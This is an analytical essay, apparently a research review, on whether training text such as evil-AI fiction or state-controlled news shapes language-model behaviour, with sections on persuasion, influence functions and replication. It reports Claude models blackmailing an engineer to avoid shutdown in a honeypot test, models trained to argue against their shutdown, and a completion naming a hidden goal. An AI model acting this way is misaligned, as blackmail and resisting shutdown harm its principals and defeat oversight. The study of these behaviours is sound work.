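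The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents. The versions that started out better aligned remained so. This result concerns the documents, not the stories by themselves, and the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. The result doesn't conflict with the finding by Baines and colleagues that a few contradictory examples can undo most of the effect of such documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would protect a model whose training rewards cheating, and in *Shallow Beliefs* about 200 million tokens of documents failed to protect such a model.

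### A lower score without better behaviour elsewhere

Before turning to documents, the team tried training on cases like the test. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but this lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests only from 22% to 15%. This average also covers sabotage and framing someone for a crime, so it isn't comparable with the 65%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the average rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

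Training on cases like the blackmail test did not improve the models' results on a held-out automated audit, in which another model probes for many kinds of misbehaviour. The commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some of this training and almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A blackmail rate near zero is therefore weak evidence of a good disposition if the model has practised on similar cases.

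The most efficient remedy was training on 3 million tokens of conversation quite unlike the test, in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant answered thoughtfully. This worked as well on the honeypot tests as 85 million tokens of practice cases, and the resulting model did better on the audit. If Claude didn't revise the answers against the constitution before training, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

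### Why a successful remedy does not identify the cause

None of these remedies removed any fiction about evil AI. To see why this matters, suppose that influences on the blackmail rate simply add up. Let f be the number of percentage points that evil-AI fiction contributes, b the contribution of everything else, and g the reduction from the documents and positive stories. Then

b + f = 65

b + f − g = 19

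Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates f and gives g = 46, so the results would be the same whether evil-AI fiction accounted for all of the blackmail or none of it. Similarly, painkillers relieve headaches that weren't caused by a lack of painkillers.

The advice conversations were the most efficient remedy, but that doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because it had read too little good advice. A remedy doesn't have to be about AI, either. *Special Persona Training* reports that the research group Geodesic trained a model on half a billion tokens of stories about perfectly benevolent angelic creatures and told it in its instructions that it was one of them, with mildly positive results.

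A remedy's success is weaker evidence about the cause if the remedy also works when the suspected cause is absent. The experiment by Tice and colleagues allows a rough check of this, although it used two-option questions and had one model per condition. On the questions based on articles, alignment documents reduced misaligned choices by about four fifths in a model trained on ordinary web text, and by nearly nine tenths in a model whose corpus had lost most of its text about AI. So such documents can work well even when there is little bad text about AI to counteract.

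The filtering in that experiment is more direct evidence for Anthropic's second claim, but not for the third, because the filter did not single out fiction.

### The argument on LessWrong

Critics made some of these points soon after the announcement. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that the research was only vaguely related to the claim on X. The post also raised the concern that the idea of hyperstition, its word for self-fulfilling misalignment, pressures people who warn about AI to keep quiet. It argued that a company that trains a dangerous system on such warnings would be responsible for the result.

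Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Anthropic began its thread with a link to a public post that left out most of the experiments on the origin of the blackmail, and it linked to a longer version only at the end. Several commenters had trouble finding any evidence for the claim until they saw the longer version.

The substantive disagreement was about what the positive stories show. One defender argued they show that text like that used in pretraining can affect a model's behaviour even after standard post-training, and that evil-AI fiction is a plausible mechanism. The defender added that post-training might be the more powerful fix even if the problem started in pretraining. But the defender conceded that the research doesn't establish that stories about misaligned AI were the cause, and suspected that role-play and a contrived scenario also had large effects.

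The critic replied that other explanations fit the same data. This seems right, and it limits the defence. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more likely under the first. The success of the stories is good evidence that pretraining text influences a finished assistant, because it would be very surprising otherwise. But a model that had learned blackmail from human characters would probably also improve after reading about admirable AI, so the stories' success hardly helps to decide whether the model learned it from human characters or evil machines.

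**Stories about human blackmailers.** Many people in fiction and news use a secret to save their jobs, and Claude may have continued the scenario as a threatened employee would. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that stories about people can change how an assistant behaves. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with an insult.

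Characters who resembled the assistant influenced it most. When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters did not have significantly more influence than stories about humans. If these results also hold in pretraining, a fictional human adviser who is courteous but sometimes ruthless could be a worse influence than the Terminator. However, the experimenters used artificial stories in high concentration, mostly in chat format, and character type had a considerably weaker effect when they mixed the stories with text resembling a pretraining corpus.

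The model may have resorted to blackmail because the scenario reads like a contrived plot. When a story mentions both an affair and an imminent shutdown, readers will probably expect a blackmail attempt. A model that has learned how plots work could supply one whether the threatened character is a machine or a person. This explanation depends on fiction in general rather than fiction about AI. *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* proposes testing whether dramatic framing increases misaligned answers even when the model is trying to make a realistic prediction. An experimenter could also test the explanation by placing the affair among hundreds of routine emails, or by giving the model an ordinary way to appeal against the shutdown.

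Reinforcement learning might have given Claude a weak tendency to seek power, with its general knowledge supplying blackmail as the means. Post-training can produce self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that models trained on answers defending their continued operation, by pointing to unfinished work and lost working relationships, also argued against shutdown in new scenarios. But those answers taught self-preservation explicitly, and nobody has shown that Claude's training contained anything similar. The 65% blackmail rate after very light post-training is also evidence against this being the main explanation.

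### The case for a persona

Anthropic's claim makes more sense alongside a theory that some of its researchers had published in February. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and machines. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Because the Assistant is an AI, the model uses what it learned about AI in pretraining to fill in whatever post-training left open, and many fictional AIs are bad role models.

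Their most vivid example comes from Claude Opus 4. They started its private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing a secret goal, and Claude filled in the goal as making paperclips. It is hard to imagine post-training that rewards an interest in paperclips, but an AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk. This is good evidence that text about AI can shape parts of the Assistant's character that post-training leaves unspecified. However, a philosopher's thought experiment, not a novel, made the paperclip example famous, and the unfinished sentence already implied that the model had something to hide.

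The theory gives no reason to attribute the blackmail to machine characters rather than human ones, because the Assistant draws on both. For example, Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

They cite Tice and colleagues for the finding that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign, but this held only for models trained on the documents late in training. Most science fiction in a real corpus is instead spread throughout pretraining.

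### Removing the stories

To find out whether fiction about evil AI caused the blackmail, experimenters would have to remove it from the training data and repeat pretraining. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) found that including fiction in BERT's training data significantly affects how the model generates characters. However, BERT can't manage an email inbox, as the blackmail scenario requires, and the question here is about evil-AI fiction rather than fiction in general.

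A suitable experiment would train models on four corpora: the original, one without evil-AI fiction, one without stories about human blackmailers, and one without either. The experimenters should replace each deleted story with a similar one, such as a story about a well-behaved robot or an office drama without blackmail, so that the corpora contain equal amounts of text about machines and offices. All the models would then get the same post-training, which should resemble Claude 4's because Anthropic's current training produces a blackmail rate of zero and would hide any difference.

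The explanations predict different changes in the blackmail rate:

| Source of the blackmail | Without evil-AI fiction | Without human blackmail stories | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil-AI fiction | Falls | No change | Falls equally |
| Human blackmail stories | No change | Falls | Falls equally |
| Both, each adding something | Falls | Falls | Falls furthest |
| Either one is sufficient | Little change | Little change | Falls |
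| Contrived plot or post-training | No change | No change | No change |

If nothing changed, the experimenters could rewrite the scenario to be less dramatic or vary the post-training, which is much cheaper than repeating pretraining.

Let Y(a, h) be the blackmail rate, where a is 1 if the corpus contains evil-AI fiction and 0 if it doesn't, and h does the same for human blackmail stories. The average effect of evil-AI fiction is

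½{[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]}

Every run contributes to this estimate, so with N runs divided equally among the corpora and plenty of test prompts, its standard error is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 5 points, 12 runs give a standard error of 2.9 points and a good chance of detecting an effect of 8 points. To check whether either kind of story is enough on its own, the experimenters need the difference between the two square brackets, which has twice the standard error, 5.8 points.

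Anthropic's claim was about internet text, so essays and news reports that describe AI as dangerous should be a third category. Crossing it with the other two would require eight corpora, but 16 runs would be enough to estimate each average effect with a standard error of 2.5 points. The experimenters should also delete reports of the blackmail test from every corpus. Anthropic had not yet published the test when it pretrained the models that Kutasov and colleagues used, but a corpus collected today contains thousands of accounts of an AI called Claude blackmailing an engineer.

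The stories would be hard to find. A blocklist can catch stories that mention Skynet but not one about a servant who schemes to avoid dismissal, which might teach a model much the same thing. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an attempt to make models resist shutdown using training data that excludes 32 words and phrases, such as "shutdown", "deleted" and "survive". If such data can make models resist shutdown, a filter has to take into account what happens in a story, not just the words it uses.

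The models wouldn't have to be enormous, since Lowet and Kurzeja ran a similar test on a model with 4 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues paid $35,000 per run, so 12 runs would cost $420,000 at that price, but a model able to manage an inbox would probably need far more training than theirs. A cheaper experiment could start with copies of a partly trained model and train each on the same amount of evil-AI fiction, human blackmail stories or neutral fiction. This would show which kind of text can cause blackmail, but not which kind caused it in Claude.

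### Does fiction change human readers?

Leistner began the article by asking whether readers had ever identified too strongly with a character. Psychologists have studied how fictional characters influence readers for decades, and one of their best-known results has not held up.

In *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* (2013), David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano randomly assigned people to spend a few minutes reading either short pieces of literary fiction or something else, such as popular fiction or nonfiction. Participants then took tests of how well they understood other people's minds. In one test, they looked at photographs of eyes and chose the word that best described what the person was feeling. Readers of literary fiction did better.

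Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2016 with 792 participants and found no benefit. In 2018, Dalya Samur, Mattie Tops and Sander Koole published four more experiments with 1,006 participants in total, none of which showed an effect. A large project that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* also failed to reproduce the result. Panero and colleagues did find that people who knew the names of more fiction authors scored higher, but this may be because perceptive people enjoy novels more.

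Taken together, the experiments suggest at most a small benefit. In a 2018 meta-analysis, David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 experiments and found that reading fiction improved social understanding by about 0.15 standard deviations. That would put the average fiction reader ahead of 56% of the comparison group. In 2024, Lena Wimmer and colleagues found a similar effect, 0.14, for a wider range of mental abilities.

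Stories are better at changing opinions about their own subject. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard pooled experiments on narrative persuasion and found that reading or watching a story correlated with beliefs (0.17), attitudes (0.19), intentions (0.17) and behaviour (0.23) that matched its message, although only a handful of studies measured behaviour. These correlations equal differences of roughly 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations, at least twice the effect on social understanding.

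A person who reads about a murderous computer may therefore come to distrust computers, but this research gives no reason to expect that person to blackmail colleagues. The claim about Claude holds only if the model also applies what it has read about AI to the character it is playing. People do nothing equivalent when they read about computers, so the modest effects of fiction on human readers are not evidence for or against Anthropic's explanation.

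## Persuasive text and evidence without retraining

Only a developer can remove stories from a commercial model's corpus and repeat pretraining, and outsiders can't even see the corpus. They can question the model in different languages and about different countries, and check whether its answers vary with the text it probably trained on. Economists who study the news have a similar problem, because no television channel lets them choose which towns receive its broadcasts.

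### State-controlled news in the corpus

The most thorough attempt to do this with models is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which concerns government-controlled news and combines six studies, most of them about China.

The researchers started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. They searched for this text in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences (a similarity of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1). About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from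 known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching documents in the corpus.

Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but that ratio counts the matches by copied text and the Wikipedia pages by web address. When they searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

Commercial developers don't disclose whether they train on such text, so the team looked for traces of it. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of the state articles and gave several models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models trained on some of the text, but little evidence of how much, because the team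 deliberately chose phrases that a model was likely to memorise, and some may have reached the corpus through foreign newspapers that quoted them.

To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched for topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then received the same assistant training in English. A judge model compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama that had only the assistant training. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The original model's answer described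 China as an autocracy, while the answer from the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles described it as a democracy.

The unscripted news is a strong control, and it had a smaller effect than the scripted news. However, the 80% figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, since a copy very slightly more favourable on every question would score 100%. The error bars cover only the choice of questions, not chance variation between training runs. The team acknowledges that the articles came at the end of pretraining, when text has the most influence.

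### Comparing languages and countries

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers should be more favourable to China's government when the question is in Chinese. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that graders couldn't tell which was which. For questions about China, nine research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable 75% of the time, compared with 53% for other questions. In a similar test with a judge model, the figure for questions about China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users produced the same pattern.

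Attributing this gap to state media assumes that Chinese and English text about China would otherwise be equally favourable, which is hard to believe. People often write more kindly about their own country, and English-language coverage of China may be unusually critical. In the Llama experiment, even the ordinary Chinese web pages made answers more favourable. Censorship could also explain part of the gap by removing criticism, even if no model learned from scripted articles.

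A comparison of 37 countries deals with some of these objections. Each country is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its media probably supply much of the text in that language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when answering in the local language instead of English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly more critical. If ordinary patriotism were the cause, the local-language answers should have favoured the government in those countries too. Poor training in small languages is also an unlikely explanation, because the trend did not appear in answers about the United States or China in the same languages.

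Public opinion is harder to rule out. People who live under a controlled press may sincerely approve of their government, partly because of what they read, and write favorably about it. The 37 countries are also not independent cases, since some of them, such as Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, share a Soviet past. But in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team reports finding the pattern again in GPT-5.5, across 38 countries.

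Together, the studies make it likely that state media have shifted the answers of commercial models, but they can't show how much of the gap between languages comes from state articles. Such answers can also have causes other than text. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese, perhaps partly because China regulates its developer.

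### A belief about China or deference to power

Even a large effect on these answers could reflect a new belief rather than a changed disposition. A new belief changes behaviour only where it is relevant, so a model that believes China is a democracy will say so in essays and quizzes. A disposition to side with authority will also lead a model to side with landlords, employers and other governments, such as France's.

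The audits suggest that the models learned beliefs about particular governments rather than general deference. On questions about the United States or Britain, the models showed no clear preference for either government in Chinese. On questions about Russia or North Korea, the judge chose the Chinese answer as more favourable between 54% and 78% of the time. General deference would have made answers about all four governments more favourable, whereas Chinese state media presumably write more warmly about Russia than about the United States. Asking the retrained copies of Llama about a rent strike or an unfair school rule would be a more direct test.

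A belief can also look like a disposition. A model that has learned that foreign agents organise most protests will disapprove of many protests. An experimenter can check for this by stating in the prompt that a particular protest is local and peaceful. If the disapproval depends on the belief, it should mostly disappear. If it remains, the model may be hostile to protest more generally.

### Fox News, town by town

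Economists have found better comparisons for people. DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* (2007) uses the slow spread of Fox News, a conservative television channel that started in October 1996. By 2000, local cable companies had added it in about 20% of American towns with cable. Neighbouring towns often got it in different years because they had different cable companies. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 across 9,256 towns, some with the channel and some without.

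Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox News. This estimate is valid only if the two groups of towns would otherwise have changed in the same way, after adjustment for population, location and cable system size. The economists tested this with elections that the channel could not have affected. Towns that had Fox News by 2000 had not been moving towards the Republicans between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. Towns that got it only after 2000 showed no extra shift by 2000. These checks are reassuring, but an earlier draft of the paper found no effect, so the result evidently depends on the data and method.

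One cable company could make the decision for many towns, so DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated their margins of error by company rather than by town. This is the same principle as counting training runs instead of prompts.

Fox News also raised the Republican vote for the Senate by 0.7 points, although it hardly covered most Senate races. Over two months, two of its main programmes mentioned the candidates in New York, where Hillary Clinton was running, 99 times and all other Senate candidates combined 73 times. The effect was not significantly larger in New York. DellaVigna and Kaplan conclude that Fox News shifted viewers' general ideology. Such a shift would be closer to a disposition than a change of opinion about one candidate is. However, people who had decided to vote for George W. Bush may have chosen the same party further down the ballot.

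Martin and Yurukoglu's *Bias in Cable News* used channel numbers instead, and found that people watch a channel more if it has a favourable position in the lineup. Among those who watched Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week because of its position, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. This estimate assumes that the channel number affects votes only through viewing. The assumption is supported by the fact that positions were unrelated to the demographics that predict viewing and voting, and to how much local satellite subscribers watched Fox News. The published version (2017) broadly confirms DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate for 2000 with new data, and finds that the effect had grown by 2008 as the audience grew and the channel became more conservative.

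### Natural experiments on models

All of these designs have possible counterparts for models:

| Source of variation | Assumption | Counterpart for models |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | Text in both languages would otherwise be equally favourable | The same |
| Towns that got Fox News early or late | Both groups of towns would otherwise have changed alike | Newspapers that blocked AI companies' web crawlers early or late |
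| Channel number | It affects votes only through viewing | Pages that a crawler captured or missed by chance |

Suppose some local newspapers blocked crawlers in 2023 and similar ones did not. Researchers could ask successive models about issues in each newspaper's area and compare how the answers changed between the two groups. Models trained before 2023 would provide a placebo test, as elections before Fox News existed did for studies of its effects. The comparison would be unreliable if the newspapers that blocked crawlers also changed their politics, or if their articles reached the corpus through other sites, as most of the Chinese state text did.

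This design has a limitation that the Fox News study doesn't. Fox News could not directly affect people who never watched it, so towns without the channel remained a usable baseline. In a single model, every topic depends on the same parameters. Let L be the effect of a newspaper's articles on answers about its own area, and G their effect on the model's answers about everything. Then

Measured difference = (L + G) − G = L

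Comparing topics within one model cancels out the general effect, G, so it can detect a local belief but not a disposition, which would change the baseline too. Detecting G requires comparing separate models, and commercial models differ by far more than one newspaper in their training data.

### One conversation and eight weeks of hints

Experiments on political persuasion show how much the size of an effect depends on how people encounter a message. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice was zero. When campaigns reached voters months early and researchers measured the result immediately, they did find effects, but these had faded by election day. In an earlier Texas experiment, Alan Gerber and three colleagues randomised a large television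 campaign and found a strong effect that had mostly disappeared about a week later. But in 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

Conversations with AI tend to have large effects in surveys. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a chat of about six minutes moved American voters nearly four points on a 100-point scale. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 12 points even when the AI wasn't told to persuade and just supplied facts and counterarguments. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to persuade without evidence. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that people were still less confident in their views up to 21 days later. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across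 Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign of comparable effects outside such studies. One reason may be that people rarely agree to be persuaded. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. As a simple approximation,

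Average effect = share of people who receive the message × average change among those who do

A survey experiment makes the first factor close to one by assigning people to the conversation.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared open persuasion with a more natural form of exposure. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use an ordinary chatbot, an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

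The result doesn't show that hiding the purpose makes an argument weaker. The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, which may have been seldom, while the open conversation was entirely about that subject. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade before the final survey. The comparison is still useful for forecasting. If only one person in 20 would choose to have the open conversation, its 21-point effect would average about one point across the population.

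### What repetition does

Decay limits what repetition can achieve in people. Suppose that each week of exposure moves opinion by a points and that a share ρ of the accumulated effect survives to the next week. After n weeks the total effect is

a(1 − ρⁿ) / (1 − ρ)

If one week's exposure has an initial effect of a, and half the effect survives each week, eight weeks of exposure produce 1.99a and a lifetime produces only 2a. Repetition would then maintain an opinion without moving it much further. The effect of Fox News did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, but the channel was still broadcasting, so the effect could have been permanent, or it could have lasted because continued viewing kept renewing it. Distinguishing these possibilities would require evidence from towns that lost the channel.

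Repetition can also make a claim more believable. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and two colleagues found that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true after encountering them several times over a few weeks. But people can get bored, change the channel or notice that someone is trying to influence them.

A model in pretraining can do none of this. It learns to predict every document the developer supplies, true or not, and forgets only through further training. In the Llama experiment, the slant carried over into the assistant's answers, although predicting a text is not the same as agreeing with it.

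When a hundred newspapers print the same government script, a person who reads one of them sees it once, but a model may train on all hundred copies. Developers try to remove duplicates, but the CulturaX dataset had already been deduplicated and 3.1 million matches remained, probably because the script was only part of each page. Waight and colleagues suspect that consistent phrasing makes such text easier for a model to learn. Their scripted articles had more effect than the unscripted ones, but the scripts may also have been more flattering. A better test would train one model on exact copies and another on paraphrases that make the same claims with the same enthusiasm.

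### Estimating the effect of dropping a document

Researchers who have a model's parameters and its training corpus can estimate a document's effect without retraining. The estimate is supposed to match leave-one-out retraining, in which an experimenter drops one document, retrains the model and compares the results. Doing this for every document would take hundreds of millions of training runs. Influence functions, a statistical method that researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017, need only the finished model.

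Let L(z, θ) be the prediction penalty on document z for a model with parameters θ, n the number of documents, and φ(θ) a score for the behaviour of interest. Then

Change in φ from dropping z ≈ (1/n) ∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how much the penalty on z would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Training on z pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, so without z they would end up a little further along this gradient. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average penalty over the whole corpus curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift small where the other documents tightly constrain the parameters, and large where they don't. Multiplying by ∇φ then converts the shift in parameters into a change in behaviour.

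The formula works well in simple cases. Suppose a model has one parameter, and minimising half the squared error over 100 numbers sets it to their average. If the average is 5 and the experimenter drops the number 15, the formula predicts a change of (5 − 15)/100, or −0.100, while the true change is −0.101.

Language models fit the assumptions much less well. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to simplify it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss surface. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the surface is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. *Concept Influence* (2026) specifies that the behaviour must also vary smoothly with the parameters. A judge's verdict on whether an answer is blackmail doesn't, so a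 researcher would have to use another proxy, such as the probability of a particular blackmail message.

Repeated text is also a problem because the method adds up the effects of separate documents. If a model already predicts a government script almost perfectly, the gradient for each copy is close to zero, and so is the sum for a thousand copies, even though removing all of them might change the model a great deal. *Under the Influence* lists the failure to capture group effects as a known weakness. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which varied one property of the corpus at a time, found that redundant and distracting text lowers performance. State media contain many near copies, so they are a particularly difficult case.

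### Checking the estimates by retraining

The usual check, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets out, is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on random subsets S₁, S₂ and so on of the corpus, and calculate

Score = rank correlation between φ(θ(Sⱼ)) and Σ τᵢ over the documents i in Sⱼ

where θ(Sⱼ) stands for the parameters after training on subset j, and τᵢ is the estimated contribution of document i. A score of one means that the method ranks all the retrained models correctly. Because only the order counts, a method could get a perfect score and still exaggerate every effect tenfold. Random subsets also contain roughly the same mixture of text, so a good score doesn't guarantee a good prediction for removing an entire forum.

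Because results vary by chance between runs, even this check requires many training runs. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes retraining several times on each subset and averaging the results. *LoRIF* (2026) tested the effect of removing single documents from the training data of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one randomly chosen document, for a total of 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed shared starting parameters and data order, which removed much of the noise.

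*MathaMAGICal* (2026) addresses the narrower question of how one particular training run would have ended with different data. Its retraining checks resume from a saved state and keep the data in the same order. The study found that whether the estimates are valid depends on the training recipe, so a successful check on one model is limited evidence that they would be valid for another.

Outsiders often lack the training corpus even when a developer releases the parameters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studied four such models. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that became stronger with misalignment, then searched an open corpus for documents that produced the same patterns. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This is limited evidence that the models learned the patterns from such stories,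 because a pattern that represents villainy should respond to stories about villains even if the model learned it mainly from something else, such as court reports. The search produces good candidates for a retraining experiment, which is still needed to test whether those documents contribute to misalignment.

If a developer publishes the whole training recipe, outsiders can also test the model after each stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined such recipes and found that most of the sycophancy was already present after pretraining and training on example conversations, and that preference training added little. These tests can show which stage produced a disposition, but not which texts did. Reading the data is not a reliable substitute for testing. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, machine learning researchers looked at training datasets and correctly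 predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right in 86%.

### Measuring exposure

Estimating a text's effect also requires knowing who was exposed to it, and people are bad at reporting their own exposure. In 2009 the political scientist Markus Prior compared surveys with audience measurements and found that Americans overstated their viewing of network news about threefold on average. In 2021 Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compared people's estimates of their digital media use with device logs, and found a correlation of only 0.38.

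Random errors of this kind hide real effects. If people's reports equal their true exposure plus random noise,

Estimated slope = true slope × r²

where r is the correlation between reported and true exposure. With an r of 0.38, a survey would find only about 14% of the true effect per hour of viewing. But errors are not always random. If aggressive teenagers exaggerate how much they play violent games, a survey can find a link where none exists.

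The Fox News study shows how much an estimate of persuasion can depend on how viewers are counted. In one sample, 16.6% of people recalled watching the channel in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded at least one full half-hour in a diary. Using the same voting data, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican under the recall measure, and 11% to 28% under the diary measure. Some of the gap reflects the diary's stricter definition of a viewer rather than bad memory, so the share of viewers persuaded means little without that definition.

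Developers can log every token a model trains on, but they still need a classifier to label the text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their matching captures only some of the state's direct intervention in the media and almost none of its indirect influence, so 1.64% is probably too low a measure of state influence. But pages about football and the weather matched at about the same rate as the corpus as a whole, and some of those matches may come from copied headlines beside an unrelated article.

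Uneven detection errors are worse than a detection rate that is equally low everywhere. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the toxic posts in English but only 45% in Swahili. An English corpus and a Swahili corpus with the same share of toxic posts would then seem to differ by a factor of two. If models trained on the two corpora were equally toxic, a researcher might conclude that toxic Swahili posts are twice as harmful as English ones.

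Outsiders have to guess a commercial model's exposure to state media from an open corpus or, in the comparison of 37 countries, from a press freedom index. The developer may have filtered the web text, bought other text or repeated some sources several times. Memorisation tests can show that a model was trained on a text, but a negative result is weak evidence that it wasn't, since models memorise only a small part of their training data. Larger models also memorise more, so differences in memorisation between models don't reliably show which one was trained on more state media. Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing how many tokens they used from each source and language, without releasing the documents.

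## Scoring choices, publication bias and replication

Even when researchers have measured exposure well, scoring the observations, publishing the result and combining it with other results can each make an effect look larger than it is, even if nobody cheats.

### Thirteen scores for the same noise blasts

In the noise task, a participant typically sets a volume and a duration 25 times. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) describes the different ways researchers have reduced these 50 numbers to a measure of aggression. Brad Bushman and Roy Baumeister added the volume and duration from the first trial only, because the opponent had not yet provoked anyone. Craig Anderson and various coauthors multiplied volume by the logarithm of duration in one paper, multiplied it by the square root of duration in another, and counted the trials with a volume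 of 8 or more in a third. Anderson and Karen Dill (2000) calculated four scores and wrote of a "convergence of findings", though they found a significant difference on only one score.

Elson and colleagues applied 13 published scores to data from their own experiments. In one experiment, 84 people played a version of the shooting game Unreal Tournament 3. Half of them killed opponents with a grenade launcher, and the others fired tennis balls from a toy gun. These are some of the results:

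| Aggression score | p-value for the difference between versions |
|---|---|
| Number of loud settings (8 to 10) | below 0.001 |
| Average volume after losing a round | 0.045 |
| Average volume | 0.074 |
| Average of volume × duration | 0.099 |
| Average duration | 0.334 |
| Volume in the first round | 0.779 |
| Duration in the first round | 0.959 |

Only the top two of the 13 scores were statistically significant. People who had played the violent version chose both loud settings and quiet ones (1 to 3) more often, and these choices partly cancelled out in the average. A researcher could have used the same data to report that the violent game made people more aggressive, made them gentler or had no effect.

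If the game had no effect and the 13 scores were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95¹³ = 49%

The real probability is lower because the scores are correlated. For example, people's average volume and average duration correlated at 0.76. But the probability is still higher than the 5% that readers assume when they see a single significant result.

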